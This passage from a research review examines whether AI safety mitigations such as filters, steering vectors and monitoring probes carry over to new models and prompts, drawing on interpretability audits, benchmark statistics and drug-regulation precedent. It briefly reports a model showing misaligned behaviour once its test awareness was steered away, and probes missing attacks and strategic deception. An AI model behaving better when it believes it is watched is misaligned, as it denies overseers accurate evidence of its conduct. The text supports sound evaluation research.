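An intervention can also change the conditions it depends on. Steel describes an irrigation project that let farmers in a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Villagers benefited at first, but the faster harvests led landowners to rent machines rather than hire labourers, which reduced poorer villagers' wages. A content filter could have a similar problem if users learn to reword blocked requests. Studying the filter's mechanism before release would not show how users will adapt.

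Cartwright and colleagues conclude that there is "no alternative but to look to your setting itself", though their method helps a developer decide what to look for there.

### How strong are claims about mechanisms?

These methods also require researchers to identify the mechanism correctly in the source setting. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state exactly which causal quantity they estimate and what they assume. If certain activations predict that a model will refuse a request, they contain information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the tested prompts. Calling them "the refusal mechanism" is a stronger claim, because it implies that the model has no other way to produce the same behaviour.

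If a model has two routes to a harmful answer, an edit that blocks one may work on a benchmark where the model mostly uses that route but fail on prompts where it uses the other.

Evidence from the source setting may also fit several descriptions of the same direction. Suppose a developer builds an honesty vector using only formal honest statements and casual dishonest ones. The vector could represent honesty, formality or a mixture, and more examples of the same kind would not show which. Joshi and colleagues propose stating the assumption that the two concepts vary separately, then checking it. Here, the developer would need some casual honest statements and some formal dishonest ones.

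Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers to see how closely researchers' wording matches their evidence. After they excluded one claim, 99 of the remaining 185 (53.5%) could be read as stronger than the method supported. A typical example is a paper that trains a probe and then reports that the model "encodes" a concept. Such wording was about equally common in abstracts and elsewhere in the papers, so the limited space in abstracts can't explain it.

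A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding under human oversight. When seven language models coded the same claims, they agreed only moderately on the gap between wording and evidence (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The audit also treated hedged claims, such as "may encode", as if they were unhedged. Some of the counted claims may be harmless, because researchers may write "the circuit" to mean only the one they found. Excluding such conventional wording lowers the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as the share of unreliable findings.

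In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Eight relied fully or partly on a measure of success, such as the effect of removing a component, instead of explaining why that measure identified the mechanism.

Lin and Liu also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section. That result is much weaker, because the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, and would have missed a section in the body.

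Lin and Liu's examples of what can go wrong are more persuasive. A 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues found that replacing part of a model's activations can produce the expected behaviour through a direction that the model doesn't normally depend on. An edit based on such a result might work in the setting where it was tested without showing how the unedited model produces the behaviour. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

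### Is success on a task enough?

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues recommend judging methods by how well they perform on a proxy task, a measurable task chosen because success on it should indicate progress towards a larger goal. They also say researchers should try simple methods first and need not fully understand why a method works.

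The main example is Anthropic's steering experiment on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but steering raised the rate to about 8%. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

Google DeepMind's researchers also expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to generalise better because people could interpret those features, but the probes mostly did not. The team says it would have struggled to reach a confident conclusion about sparse autoencoders without testing them on such tasks, because earlier measures, such as how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations, did not show whether it was useful.

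Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. Two explanations of a model may predict the same success on the proxy but different results elsewhere. For Sonnet 4.5, the rise to 8% could mean that the vector only removed test awareness, exposing the model's usual behaviour, or that it also disrupted something else. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty.

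They also warn that researchers can optimise too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They advise looking regularly for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge. *balancing rigor and utility*, a response to their proposal, supports the general approach but objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal.

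When developers can test a mitigation in the target setting, the pragmatic approach has a clear advantage because they can use a task from that setting. The objection is stronger for future models and for settings developers can't access. But stating assumptions is useful there only if it helps researchers predict which mitigations will carry over, and Joshi and colleagues list this as an open question for edits to models.

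### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar prompts

There is some evidence that causal knowledge helps with a related problem, predicting when a model will answer correctly after its prompts are changed. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 3 8B in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using five tasks and two kinds of change for each, such as adding spelling mistakes or translating the prompt.

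Their most successful method checks whether the model still computes the intermediate results it used on familiar prompts. One task asks whether an item's price falls between two limits. Suppose the model usually works out whether the price is above the lower limit, and the researchers know which part of the activations carries that result. A new prompt in lira has a price of 8 and limits of 5 and 10. The researchers copy that part of the activations from the lira prompt into a run on a familiar dollar prompt with the same limits and a price of 3. This should make the model treat the dollar price as above the lower limit and change its answer from no to yes. If it does, the model has probably processed the lira prompt in its usual way and is more likely to have answered it correctly.

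This method gave the best predictions in eight of the ten changed settings and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. In a task where the model had to identify the right person in a sentence, the method's AUC was 0.997 after the researchers changed the language of the names. Predictions based on the model's confidence in its answer had an AUC of at most 0.77.

Part of this improvement could come from the new method itself rather than from the choice of causal features. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on different parts of the activations, which gives a fairer comparison. These averages are calculated from their results:

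| What the probe reads | AUC, familiar prompts | AUC, changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Features outside the known causal variables | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Known causal variables | 0.90 | 0.78 |

On familiar prompts, the probe on causal variables was hardly better than the probe on the last token. On changed prompts, its advantage grew to 0.07. All of that advantage came from three of the five tasks, and the probes performed almost identically on the other two, MMLU and an instruction-following task.

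MMLU covers many unrelated subjects, so Huang and colleagues could describe only a small part of how the model answers its questions. On familiar MMLU questions, their main method had a slightly lower AUC than the model's confidence (0.79 compared with 0.81), but it had a higher AUC when they added distracting text (0.81 compared with 0.77). Most safety problems probably resemble MMLU more than the price task, because harmful requests take many forms and researchers know only parts of the mechanisms involved.

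These results are compatible with the disappointing ones for sparse autoencoders, because a feature can be interpretable without affecting the model's answer. Huang and colleagues chose features that earlier experiments had shown to affect the answer.

Their method also avoids part of the extrapolator's circle, because it doesn't need the correct answers to the new prompts. It does need the prompts themselves, and the researchers have to run the model several times on each one. The researchers used it to predict whether answers are correct, so the study doesn't show that the same approach would predict a mitigation's benefit.

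### Formal transportability in interpretability

Joshi and colleagues write that interpretability researchers have "largely not yet adopted" the tools of transportability theory. Mechanistic Validity's *A12 — Transportability (Pearl & Bareinboim)*, part of an online framework for assessing claims about mechanisms, describes how they could. An analyst would draw a selection diagram for two models and use the do-calculus to decide whether a finding carries over from one to the other. In May 2026, however, the page listed the program for this analysis as an unimplemented stub, and no finished version appears to have followed.

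The framework also describes a simpler test that compares circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task. Its score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of differences}}{\text{size of circuit 1} + \text{size of circuit 2}}.$$

If two circuits have ten connections each and share nine, they differ in two connections, one from each circuit, and the score is 0.9. The framework treats scores above 0.8 as a sign that the structure carries over. But researchers have to find the circuit in both models before they can calculate the score, which brings back the extrapolator's circle.

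The same mechanism can form in different layers, even in similar models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine versions of each size that differed only in their random starting point. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in training, after about 2 billion tokens, but not always in the same layer. In the smallest models, they tended to form in either layer 3 or 4. An edit to one of those layers could therefore miss the heads in another version of the same model.

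Newer methods are meant to reduce how much researchers must learn about the target. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses the importance of components in a small model to predict a larger model's circuit. This worked partially across two model families and six tasks, and sometimes worked better than a standard search in the larger model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) studies how to tell whether two models share an explanation without first describing that explanation.

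The closest formal work is *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025), which defines when a prediction is "circuit-transportable". Its circuits are combinations of causal mechanisms in general, not components found inside a language model. The theory also starts from an assumed list of which mechanisms the source and target share. Because this list may be wrong, its method searches over alternatives. A developer applying the theory to a safety edit would still need evidence from the target to choose among them.

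## How much evidence is enough to rely on a mitigation in a new setting?

Running more prompts from the old benchmark rarely makes up for missing tests in a new setting. More prompts of one kind give a more precise estimate for that kind. The developer has to test several kinds of prompt to find out how much the mitigation's effect varies between them.

### What 300 clean answers show

Suppose a model with a mitigation gives no harmful answers to 300 test prompts. The calculation used earlier for a probe's false alarms puts the true rate of harmful answers below about 1% with 95% confidence. For $n$ prompts, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications.

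The limit holds only if the prompts are independent. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings of each of 30 requests, and the wording never changes the answer, the evaluator has tested only 30 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 10%. The limit also applies only to prompts of the kind tested. Testing more short prompts, however many, would not have revealed that Kramár and colleagues' linear probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts.

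Repeated runs of the same prompt can also make a test look larger than it is. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues on tests that run each coding problem several times. The usual confidence interval, which counts every answer as a separate case, was about twice as wide as it should be for the problems in the test and about half as wide for new problems.

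Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 problems and never solves the other 50, and an evaluator runs each problem ten times. The usual 95% confidence interval for 1,000 answers is 47% to 53%. That is too wide for these 100 problems, where the model's success rate is exactly 50%. For new problems, the interval should be 40% to 60%, because the evaluator has sampled only 100 problems.

A clean result, meaning no harm was observed, is weaker evidence when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely such a result would be under two possible harm rates. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the test barely helps show whether a mitigation has halved a harm that rare. Kaur audited eight sets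 of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Evaluators can learn more from each attempt by using attacks that succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. In Kaur's invented example, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, so a single failed attack is nine times as likely if the model is safe. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both models, its failure is no evidence of safety.

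### Six benchmarks or one large one

The uncertainty in a mitigation's average effect has two sources. The true effect differs from benchmark to benchmark, with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and each benchmark measures its own effect with some sampling variance, $v$. With $K$ benchmarks, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\tau^2 + v}{K}.$$

Suppose $\tau$, the standard deviation of the mitigation's effect across benchmarks, is 6 points, and the mitigation lowers the rate of harmful answers from 30% to 10% on a benchmark of 200 prompts. The sampling variance $v$ is then about 15, and the standard error of the estimated average effect across all such benchmarks is 7.1 points. Increasing the benchmark to 10,000 prompts cuts $v$ to 0.3 but lowers the standard error only to 6.0 points. Using six benchmarks of 200 prompts each lowers it to 2.9 points, with less than an eighth as many prompts.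 The developer can also estimate $\tau$ from six benchmarks, which is impossible with only one.

Even a precise average can be a poor guide to a particular new setting. For this, statisticians use a prediction interval, which *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) describes as covering the true effect in a future comparable study with a chosen probability. *Precision Mental Health* (2025), on predicting the effects of treatments for depression, gives a common formula:

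$$\bar\Delta \pm t_{K-2}\sqrt{SE^2 + \tau^2}.$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average effect and $SE$ is its standard error. The multiplier $t_{K-2}$ comes from Student's t distribution with $K-2$ degrees of freedom. It is larger when there are few benchmarks, because the estimate of $\tau$ is then unreliable.

Suppose a mitigation has an average effect of −12 points across six benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 6 points between them, and each benchmark is large enough to ignore sampling noise. The standard error is $6/\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of about −18 to −6. The 95% prediction interval for the effect on a new benchmark is $-12 \pm 2.78 \times \sqrt{6^2 + 2.4^2}$, or about −30 to +6. The mitigation almost certainly helps on average across benchmarks like these, but it has roughly a 7% chance of increasing harm on the next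 one.

With 30 benchmarks and the same average and spread, the confidence interval would narrow to about −14 to −10, while the prediction interval would still run from −24.5 to +0.5. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports both kinds of interval and says that the prediction interval does not shrink as researchers add datasets. Strictly, it does narrow at first, as the estimates of the average and spread improve, but in this example it always extends at least about 12 points either side of the average.

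The same paper calls a result "generalisable to new datasets" if it is statistically significant when the datasets are treated as a sample from a larger population. If this requires only a significant average effect, the mitigation tested on six benchmarks would qualify even though it might do harm on the seventh.

With only three benchmarks, the multiplier is 12.7 and the prediction interval runs from −100 to +76, which is so wide that it is almost useless to the developer. A developer who fits a probe can get the several results needed for this calculation from a leave-one-dataset-out test.

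The formula assumes that effects follow a bell curve and that the new setting comes from the same population as the benchmarks, but developers seldom choose benchmarks at random. If all six consist of short English questions, the interval does not apply to an agent working in Hindi. If the developer reports only the benchmarks where the mitigation did well, the next result is likely to be worse than the interval suggests, much as Allcott found with the first sites to test energy letters.

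### When part of the target is untested

Suppose a benchmark covers the kinds of prompt that make up 80% of prompts in the target setting, and the model gives harmful answers to 2% of them with the mitigation on. Nobody has tested the other 20%. The overall rate of harmful answers could be anywhere from 1.6% (0.8 × 2%), if none of the untested prompts led to harm, to 21.6% (1.6% + 20%), if all of them did. Testing more prompts of the covered kinds can't narrow this range, because its width equals the untested share.

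Reweighting a benchmark can't make up for cases it doesn't contain. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) reweights one benchmark to predict a language model's score on another, and relies on the first covering everything in the second. When the two differ too much, the paper recommends making the first more diverse.

A causal assumption can sometimes narrow the range without new tests. Suppose the mitigation is a filter that can only withhold answers, and the developer knows from old logs that the model gave harmful answers to 10% of the untested prompts before the filter existed. Each prompt belongs to one of four types:

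- harmful answer with or without the mitigation
- harmless answer with or without it
- harmful answer only without it
- harmful answer only with it

A filter that only withholds answers can't turn a harmless answer into a harmful one. The harm rate on the untested prompts is therefore at most 10%, and the overall rate is between 1.6% and 3.6%. We can't assume the same of an edit to the model's activations, since steering vectors shift many answers in the opposite direction from the one intended.

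*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) presents a general method for finding such bounds when a selection diagram and the available data don't determine a single answer. The method represents unmeasured factors as a mixture of response types like the four above. If the diagram shows that source and target share a mechanism, its mixture must be the same in both. A computer then searches all the mixtures that fit the data for the one with the worst result in the target.

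In the simplest case, the new setting differs only in its mix of prompts, and that mix is unknown. If a mitigation has an effect of −20 points on bare prompts and −4 on context-rich ones, its overall effect in the target must lie between those values, as long as the target contains only those two kinds of prompt. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that, for variables with a limited number of values, their bound is as narrow as the data and diagram allow. They use neural networks to approximate it in larger problems. More data from the source can't remove the remaining uncertainty, because it comes from what is unknown about the target.

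One of their constructed examples compares three classifiers in two source settings and a target:

| What the classifier uses | Error, source 1 | Error, source 2 | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the label and an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Only causes of the label | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Only a consequence of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

A developer who chose the classifier with the lowest error in the source setting would pick the one that fails in the target setting. A classifier that uses only causes of the label is safe but inaccurate. The best classifier relies on an effect of the label, and it works because the mechanism that produces this effect is the same in both settings. The developer would need a correct causal diagram to know in advance that the mechanism stays the same.

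A range of possible harm rates may be enough to make a decision. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose asking whether an action remains justified for every value in the range. A company that can accept a harm rate of 5% could use the filter, whose rate is at most 3.6%, but not a mitigation whose rate might be 21.6%.

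### Varying prompts, models and graders together

In a crossed design, an evaluator runs every set of prompts on every model, with the mitigation on and off, and has every grader score every response. Six sets of prompts, four models and three graders give 72 estimates of the mitigation's effect from only 24 pairs of test runs, because the graders all score the same responses.

Changing one factor at a time requires fewer tests but can miss effects that appear only in combination. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) crossed four language-model graders with several prompting strategies, tasks and languages, producing more than a million valid scores. The effect of a prompting strategy depended on which model was grading. Testing the strategies on only one grader could not have shown this.

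Researchers can analyse a crossed design with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how much of the variation comes from each factor. In simplified form, the variance of the average effect is

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_P} + \frac{\sigma_M^2}{n_M} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{n_G} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n_P\,n_M\,n_G},$$

where $P$, $M$ and $G$ stand for sets of prompts, models and graders, each $n$ is the number tested, and $R$ is the remaining variation.

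Suppose the standard deviations are 6 points for prompts, 8 for models, 3 for graders and 4 for the remaining variation. With six sets of prompts, two models and one grader, the standard error is 7.0 points. Doubling the number of prompt sets lowers it only to 6.7, while doubling the number of models lowers it to 5.6. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, uses a similar calculation to decide whether an audit needs more repeated runs, more models or both.

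The calculation treats the models tested as a sample of those someone might use the mitigation on. A developer who cares about only one of them should use that model's results. Small samples are a problem here too. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, treats three families of prompts as a sample of the strategies in common use, but three families give only a rough idea of how much those strategies vary.

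Scores can depend heavily on the grader. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between graders accounted for more than 94% of the variance in models' average scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, under the default settings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that switching the grading model could cause a 56-percentage-point change in the share of errors that were too lenient.

These figures exaggerate the problem when measuring a mitigation's effect, because a bias that is the same with and without the mitigation cancels out. The grader term in the formula should therefore describe how much graders disagree about the effect, which may be much less than they disagree about the scores.

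The evaluator also has to divide a fixed budget between new prompts and repeated runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that uses a few repeats to check how much a model's results vary on the same task. If repeated runs usually agree, most of the budget can go to new prompts. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs for each model configuration, the method's confidence intervals were typically 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

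### Correcting a benchmark with a small target sample

A small test in the target setting can correct an estimate from much larger benchmarks. In the six-benchmark example, the forecast for the target setting was −12 points, with a standard error of 6.5. Suppose the developer tests the mitigation on prompts from that setting and measures an effect of −5 points, with a standard error of 4. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error gives a combined estimate of about −7 points, with a standard error of 3.4.

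The target sample gets 72% of the weight, even though the benchmarks may contain many times more prompts. Adding prompts to the benchmarks would hardly change this, since most of their uncertainty comes from differences between them. If the developer has reason to think the target is unlike any of the benchmarks, the target sample should get all the weight.

Labelling may be the main expense, because people have to read the responses. Prediction-powered inference reduces this cost by having a language model grade many responses from the target and people label a random few. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic estimate as

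$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of responses that the grader calls harmful. For each of the $m$ labelled responses, $\hat Y_j$ is the grader's verdict and $Y_j$ is the person's, where 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless. The sum measures how much the grader overstates harm, so the estimate is valid even if the grader is biased, as *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) notes.

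Suppose the grader flags 14% of 10,000 responses as harmful. People label 300 other responses from the same setting and find that the grader wrongly flagged eight and missed two. It overstates harm by 6 in 300, or 2 points, so the corrected rate is 12%. The margin of error is about 2.2 points, compared with 3.7 for the 300 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the grader would take almost 870 human labels. To measure a mitigation's effect, the developer needs such labels both with the mitigation on and with it off.

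The labels used to correct for a grader's errors should come from the target setting. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can fail otherwise, because it assumes that the grader's average error is the same on the benchmark and in the target. Take a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On a benchmark where 40% of answers are harmful, it misses more harmful answers than it falsely flags harmless ones, so it reports 39%, 1 point too low. In a target setting where only 5% are harmful, it reports 9.25%. A developer who applied the benchmark's correction would add 1 point and get 10.25%, about twice the true rate.

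Correcting for sensitivity and specificity instead would give exactly 5%, as long as both rates are the same in the target. That is a weaker assumption, but new styles of answer can make it false. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) recommends recalibrating a model's predictions when the group being studied differs from the model's training population.

### What regulators accept from elsewhere

Drug regulators have long had to decide when to accept trial results from abroad. The FDA's *Guidance on Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), known internationally as ICH E5, came from regulators and drug companies in the European Union, Japan and the United States. It allows a company to use foreign trials without repeating the whole programme, but the regulator may ask for a bridging study, a limited study in the new region to check whether the foreign results apply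 there.

The size of the study depends on the drug and the regions. A company may need no study if the drug is unlikely to behave differently in different populations and medical practice is similar. A study of a short-term measure such as blood pressure may be enough if differences between the populations are likely to change how the drug behaves, but doctors in the new region know that type of drug well. A controlled trial is usually necessary if the dose is in doubt, medical practice differs, or the type of drug is unfamiliar.

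The guidance lists warning signs that a drug may work differently elsewhere, including a steep relation between dose and effect and dependence on a single metabolic pathway. A developer could look for similar signs in a steering vector, such as an effect that changes sharply with the vector's strength.

If the bridging study gives similar results, the regulator can normally rely on the foreign data. If a different dose gives similar results, the company can often adjust the dose, much as Bonás and colleagues needed a higher strength for their edit in the larger Ministral model. If the study fails to confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company needs more trials. A study large enough to show a benefit may be too small to detect rare side effects. According to the guidance, assessing serious side effects in the 1% range takes about 300 patients, which matches the $3/n$ rule.

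For a language model, a small test in the new setting, with the mitigation on and off, would serve as a bridging study. Skipping this test would be harder to justify than waiving a bridging study for a drug. Drug regulators can waive a study because doctors have years of experience with related drugs, but related mitigations have often behaved differently on new models and prompts.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, allows a developer to do less testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no other reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

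The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safety mitigations that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

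The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. It then doesn't have to get independent outside evaluations of that risk, give outside researchers free access for later monitoring, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

This is a sensible rule for harms that depend on ability, such as help with designing weapons, because a less capable model can usually do less damage. The rule is weaker for mitigations, because two models with the same ability scores can respond differently to the same edit, and a probe can lose half its detection rate after an update. The last condition covers only known differences, so a developer who has not looked for any could meet it. Trott's objection to extrapolation applies here too, since the people who know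 least can make the inference most easily.

Other parts of the chapter limit this problem. The more developers' decision about a risk depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly they must evaluate it, including against attacks. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold, and update the case if any of them occurs. Developers might similarly state that the evidence for a mitigation no longer applies after a model update or once users begin sending much longer prompts.

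### Auditing each step

A claim about safety in real use often combines several studies, each of which may be sound. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes checking how the studies connect. For each study, the auditor records the system tested, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If any of these differ between one study's conclusion and the next study's starting point, the claim needs evidence that the difference doesn't matter.

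In one of Reynolds's hypothetical examples, a model in one study correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant texts, and lawyers in another study catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. Neither study measures how often the tool overlooks a decisive case. If it does so in 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations they see, a fifth of the final documents are seriously defective despite these results.

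Companies selling legal research tools made a similar leap when they advertised the tools as free of invented content because they drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found invented content in responses to more than 17% of queries to tools from two major companies.

Studies can match in all five respects and still give the wrong answer when combined. Reynolds therefore also asks whether anything that changes the effect in one step was averaged out before the next, and whether the steps share data or errors. In Karne's monitoring study, the linear probe missed 57% of indirect requests and Gemma answered 53%. Multiplying these shares gives an estimate that Gemma would answer 30% of indirect requests without an alarm. The real figure was about 42%, because the probe did worst on the requests that Gemma answered.

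Reynolds distinguishes relying on a chain of studies from running a direct test that replaces the chain. A law firm that measures errors in its own finished documents doesn't need to establish that the model has general legal ability. Likewise, a developer who tests a mitigation thoroughly in the new setting doesn't need to prove that the original benchmark result carries over.

Mukundan and colleagues would require institutions to write a "Validity Case" for each claim that affects people's opportunities. It would set out the claim, the evidence, the permitted uses and what happens if the evidence fails, such as narrowing the use or reconsidering past decisions. For example, evidence that an edit reduces racial bias in screening IT résumés would permit using the edit for IT jobs, but an employer hiring nurses would need more evidence.

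Such audits can reveal that two studies used different prompts or graders, but they are less useful against an effect modifier that nobody has thought of. Reynolds shows how to carry out an audit using a hypothetical law firm, but this example doesn't test whether the audit would catch failures that an ordinary review would miss.

### The cost of being wrong

The right amount of evidence depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $q$ be the probability that the mitigation is inadequate in the new setting, $L$ the cost of relying on it if so, and $D$ the cost of delaying unnecessarily if it is adequate. Relying on it has the lower expected cost when

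$$q < \frac{D}{D+L}.$$

If a wrong release is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer can accept up to a 9% chance of being wrong. The mitigation with a 7% chance of increasing harm on a new benchmark would then pass, if any reduction in harm is adequate. If a wrong release is 1,000 times as bad, the chance of being wrong has to be below 0.1%, and the same mitigation would fail.

A fixed statistical standard doesn't account for how much harm a failure would cause. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, stricter than the usual 0.05. This reduces false discoveries, but it could be needlessly strict for a mitigation meant to prevent rude answers and too lenient for one meant to prevent help with biological weapons.

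Assuming the worst is not always safer either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating a 95% upper limit as the expected rate can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose an old mitigation let through 15 harmful answers in 3,000, or 0.5%, and a new one let through none in 100. The upper limit for the new one is 3%, so a developer who compared that limit with 0.5% would keep the old mitigation, even though the new one may well be better.

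The expected rate for the new mitigation depends on what the developer assumed before the test. Two common ways of assuming as little as possible give rates of 1% and 0.5%. The paper recommends using real prior information instead, which here could be the results of similar mitigations. The developer could also run a few hundred more prompts, which would probably cost less than choosing the wrong mitigation.

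A company can lower $L$ by releasing a mitigation to a small group of users first and keeping the old safeguards running. The small release also provides evidence from the target setting. This approach works for harms that are common enough to appear in the small release and mild enough to tolerate there.

For the rarest harms, more testing of the same kind becomes impractical. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs in fewer than about 1.4 of every 100,000 prompts, even finding no harm in 100,000 test prompts can't double the odds that a mitigation has halved the rate. Kaur argues that evidence other than benchmarks then has to justify the release.
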